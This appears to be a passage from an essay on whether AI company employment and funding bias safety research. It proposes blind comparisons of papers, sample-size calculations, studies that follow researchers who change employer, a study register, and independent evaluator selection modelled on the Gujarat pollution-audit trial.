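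In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports that most safety researchers wanted to build human-level AI "eventually, but not soon", while industry professionals were more divided. Asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Judging by the published percentages, the industry group had only about 14 people, so chance could easily explain its difference from the academics. The much larger gap between safety researchers and the other two groups suggests that a person's field may matter more than their employer, although most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

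Interviews give some support to the idea that companies attract different people than universities do. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Company staff were more likely than academics to see a clear path to AI that can do AI research, and some said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the leading companies. But expecting rapid progress may lead people to favour restriction. One company researcher said that academics avoid the subject of AI doing AI research for fear of losing funding. If so, university funding could also discourage some research that implies a need for restriction.

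Many company staff support at least the option of slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Pachocki later doubted that any company could responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

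This makes it hard to argue that everyone who favours restraint avoids the companies. But the signatories asked for the means to slow development, not for an immediate slowdown or a limit on any product. OpenAI's chief executive told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore much less risky for an OpenAI employee than publishing a reason to withdraw one of the company's models.

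### Comparing papers without knowing who paid

A direct test would compare company and independent papers on the same list of risks, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Researchers would draw papers on each risk at random from company websites, preprint servers, conferences and policy journals. An assistant would remove the authors' names, employers and funders, and disguise other clues that could easily identify a company paper, such as access to an unreleased model.

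Two coders would then decide independently whether each paper's results implied a mitigation, a restriction, both or neither, and would record the authors' recommendations separately. If company papers reported as many serious dangers as independent ones but recommended restrictions less often, the difference would come from how the authors interpreted their results.

Coders should also note whether a paper's question could have led to a finding that implied limits on deployment. Suppose 10 per cent of company papers and 20 per cent of independent papers asked such a question, and 40 per cent of those in each group found a danger serious enough to imply limits. Such findings would appear in 4 per cent of company papers and 8 per cent of independent papers. The whole gap would come from the choice of questions, which is agenda bias.

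If such findings are rare, the test needs a large sample. The usual formula for the number of papers in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the true shares in the two groups. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the groups are the same, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For shares of 4 and 8 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.112 ÷ 0.0016, or about 550 papers in each group. The table gives the result for other invented shares.

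| Company papers | Independent papers | Papers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | About 1,860 |
| 4% | 8% | About 550 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |

Delaney and colleagues found only 80 company papers for their 2024 study. Comparing those with 80 university papers would give less than a one in five chance of detecting a difference between rates of 4 and 8 per cent. The 2026 conference dataset is larger, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind account for at most 232 of its papers. Comparing 232 papers with 2,000 independent ones would raise the chance to about 60 per cent.

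Coding errors would increase the number of papers needed. If coders missed a fifth of the restriction-implying papers and wrongly included 2 per cent of the rest, true shares of 4 and 8 per cent would be measured as 5.1 and 8.2 per cent. The test would then need about 1,000 papers in each group.

The coders' rate of agreement can also be misleading when one answer is rare. Two people who each picked 6 per cent of the papers at random as restriction-implying would agree on about 89 per cent of them. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by its maximum possible value. If the coders instead agreed on 95 per cent of papers, their kappa would be (0.95 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.56, which is only moderate agreement.

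Researchers could use a smaller sample if they studied only evaluations of dangerous capabilities, because a larger share of these should produce results that imply restrictions. But the conference dataset contains only about 56 such papers from all sources, so researchers would have to add company reports on new models, where the most relevant results often appear.

### Following researchers who change employer

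Comparing papers can't separate the effect of a company's money from the effect of whom it hires. Following the same researchers before and after they change jobs would help. Suppose the share of papers with findings that imply restrictions fell from 8 to 4 per cent among people who joined companies, and from 8 to 7 per cent among similar people who stayed in universities over the same years. The estimated effect of joining a company would be the difference between the two falls, or 3 percentage points.

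If a researcher turned to mitigations two years before joining a company, the change of interest may have led to the job rather than the reverse. Papers that appear soon after a move may describe work from the previous post, so the analysis should leave out roughly the first year. Researchers who leave companies provide a second check. If employment had been holding down their share of findings that imply restrictions, that share should rise after they leave. However, they may have left because they disagreed with the company, and non-disclosure agreements may stop them from publishing what they know.

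This design would still combine several effects of employment, including new data, assigned projects and publication rules. Awarding company grants by lottery would isolate the effect of money better, because any later difference between winners and losers beyond chance would come from the grant. But a lottery would not show how the company's choice of subject had affected what people proposed.

### A register of planned studies

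Researchers can't use any of these designs to find a study that a company never published. For that, they would need a register in which companies recorded each study's question, model, main measurement and reporting date before running it. Anyone could then list overdue studies and check published reports against the original plans.

A list of unpublished studies would not show what they found. If a company registered 100 studies and published 60, the other 40 might include every dangerous finding, or they might all be experiments that didn't work. As with the antidepressant trials, an independent body would need to see the unpublished results and report how many were unfavourable.

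The register could begin with tests that companies use to decide whether to release a model, so that it doesn't have to cover every quick experiment. A company could protect its secrets by depositing a sealed plan and publishing only the plan's date and a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The number of deposits would have to be public, because otherwise a company could deposit ten plans and open only the one that turned out well. Universities would also need to register their studies, because they too can leave unwelcome results unpublished.

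### When someone else chooses the auditor

A trial in Gujarat, India, tested whether changing who chose and paid auditors would change what they reported. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to submit yearly pollution audits. Normally, each plant hired its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

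The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system, in which an outside team chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

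Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 80 per cent. Plants also reduced their pollution by 28 per cent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more accurately under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. A study of AI researchers who change employer would try to provide similar evidence. The old system had safeguards, such as a three-year limit on auditing the same plant and a threat to disqualify dishonest auditors, but these were not enough.

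The trial tested all the changes together, so Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. An AI company that chooses and pays its evaluator creates a similar conflict of interest, but the evaluator's work is harder to check. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, standard ways of measuring pollution and a regulator that could shut a plant down. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they often disagree about what a test result means. Choosing at random among four or five evaluators might also send a cybersecurity specialist to assess a biological risk.

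Some of the changes would be easier to transfer. A central fund could pay evaluators a fixed fee, an outside body could choose among those qualified to assess a particular risk, and a second team could repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. But more honest reports might not change the companies' behaviour. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on the more reliable readings. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

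Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, and the plants paid a fixed fee. AI companies could likewise pay for their evaluations without choosing the evaluator or negotiating the fee.
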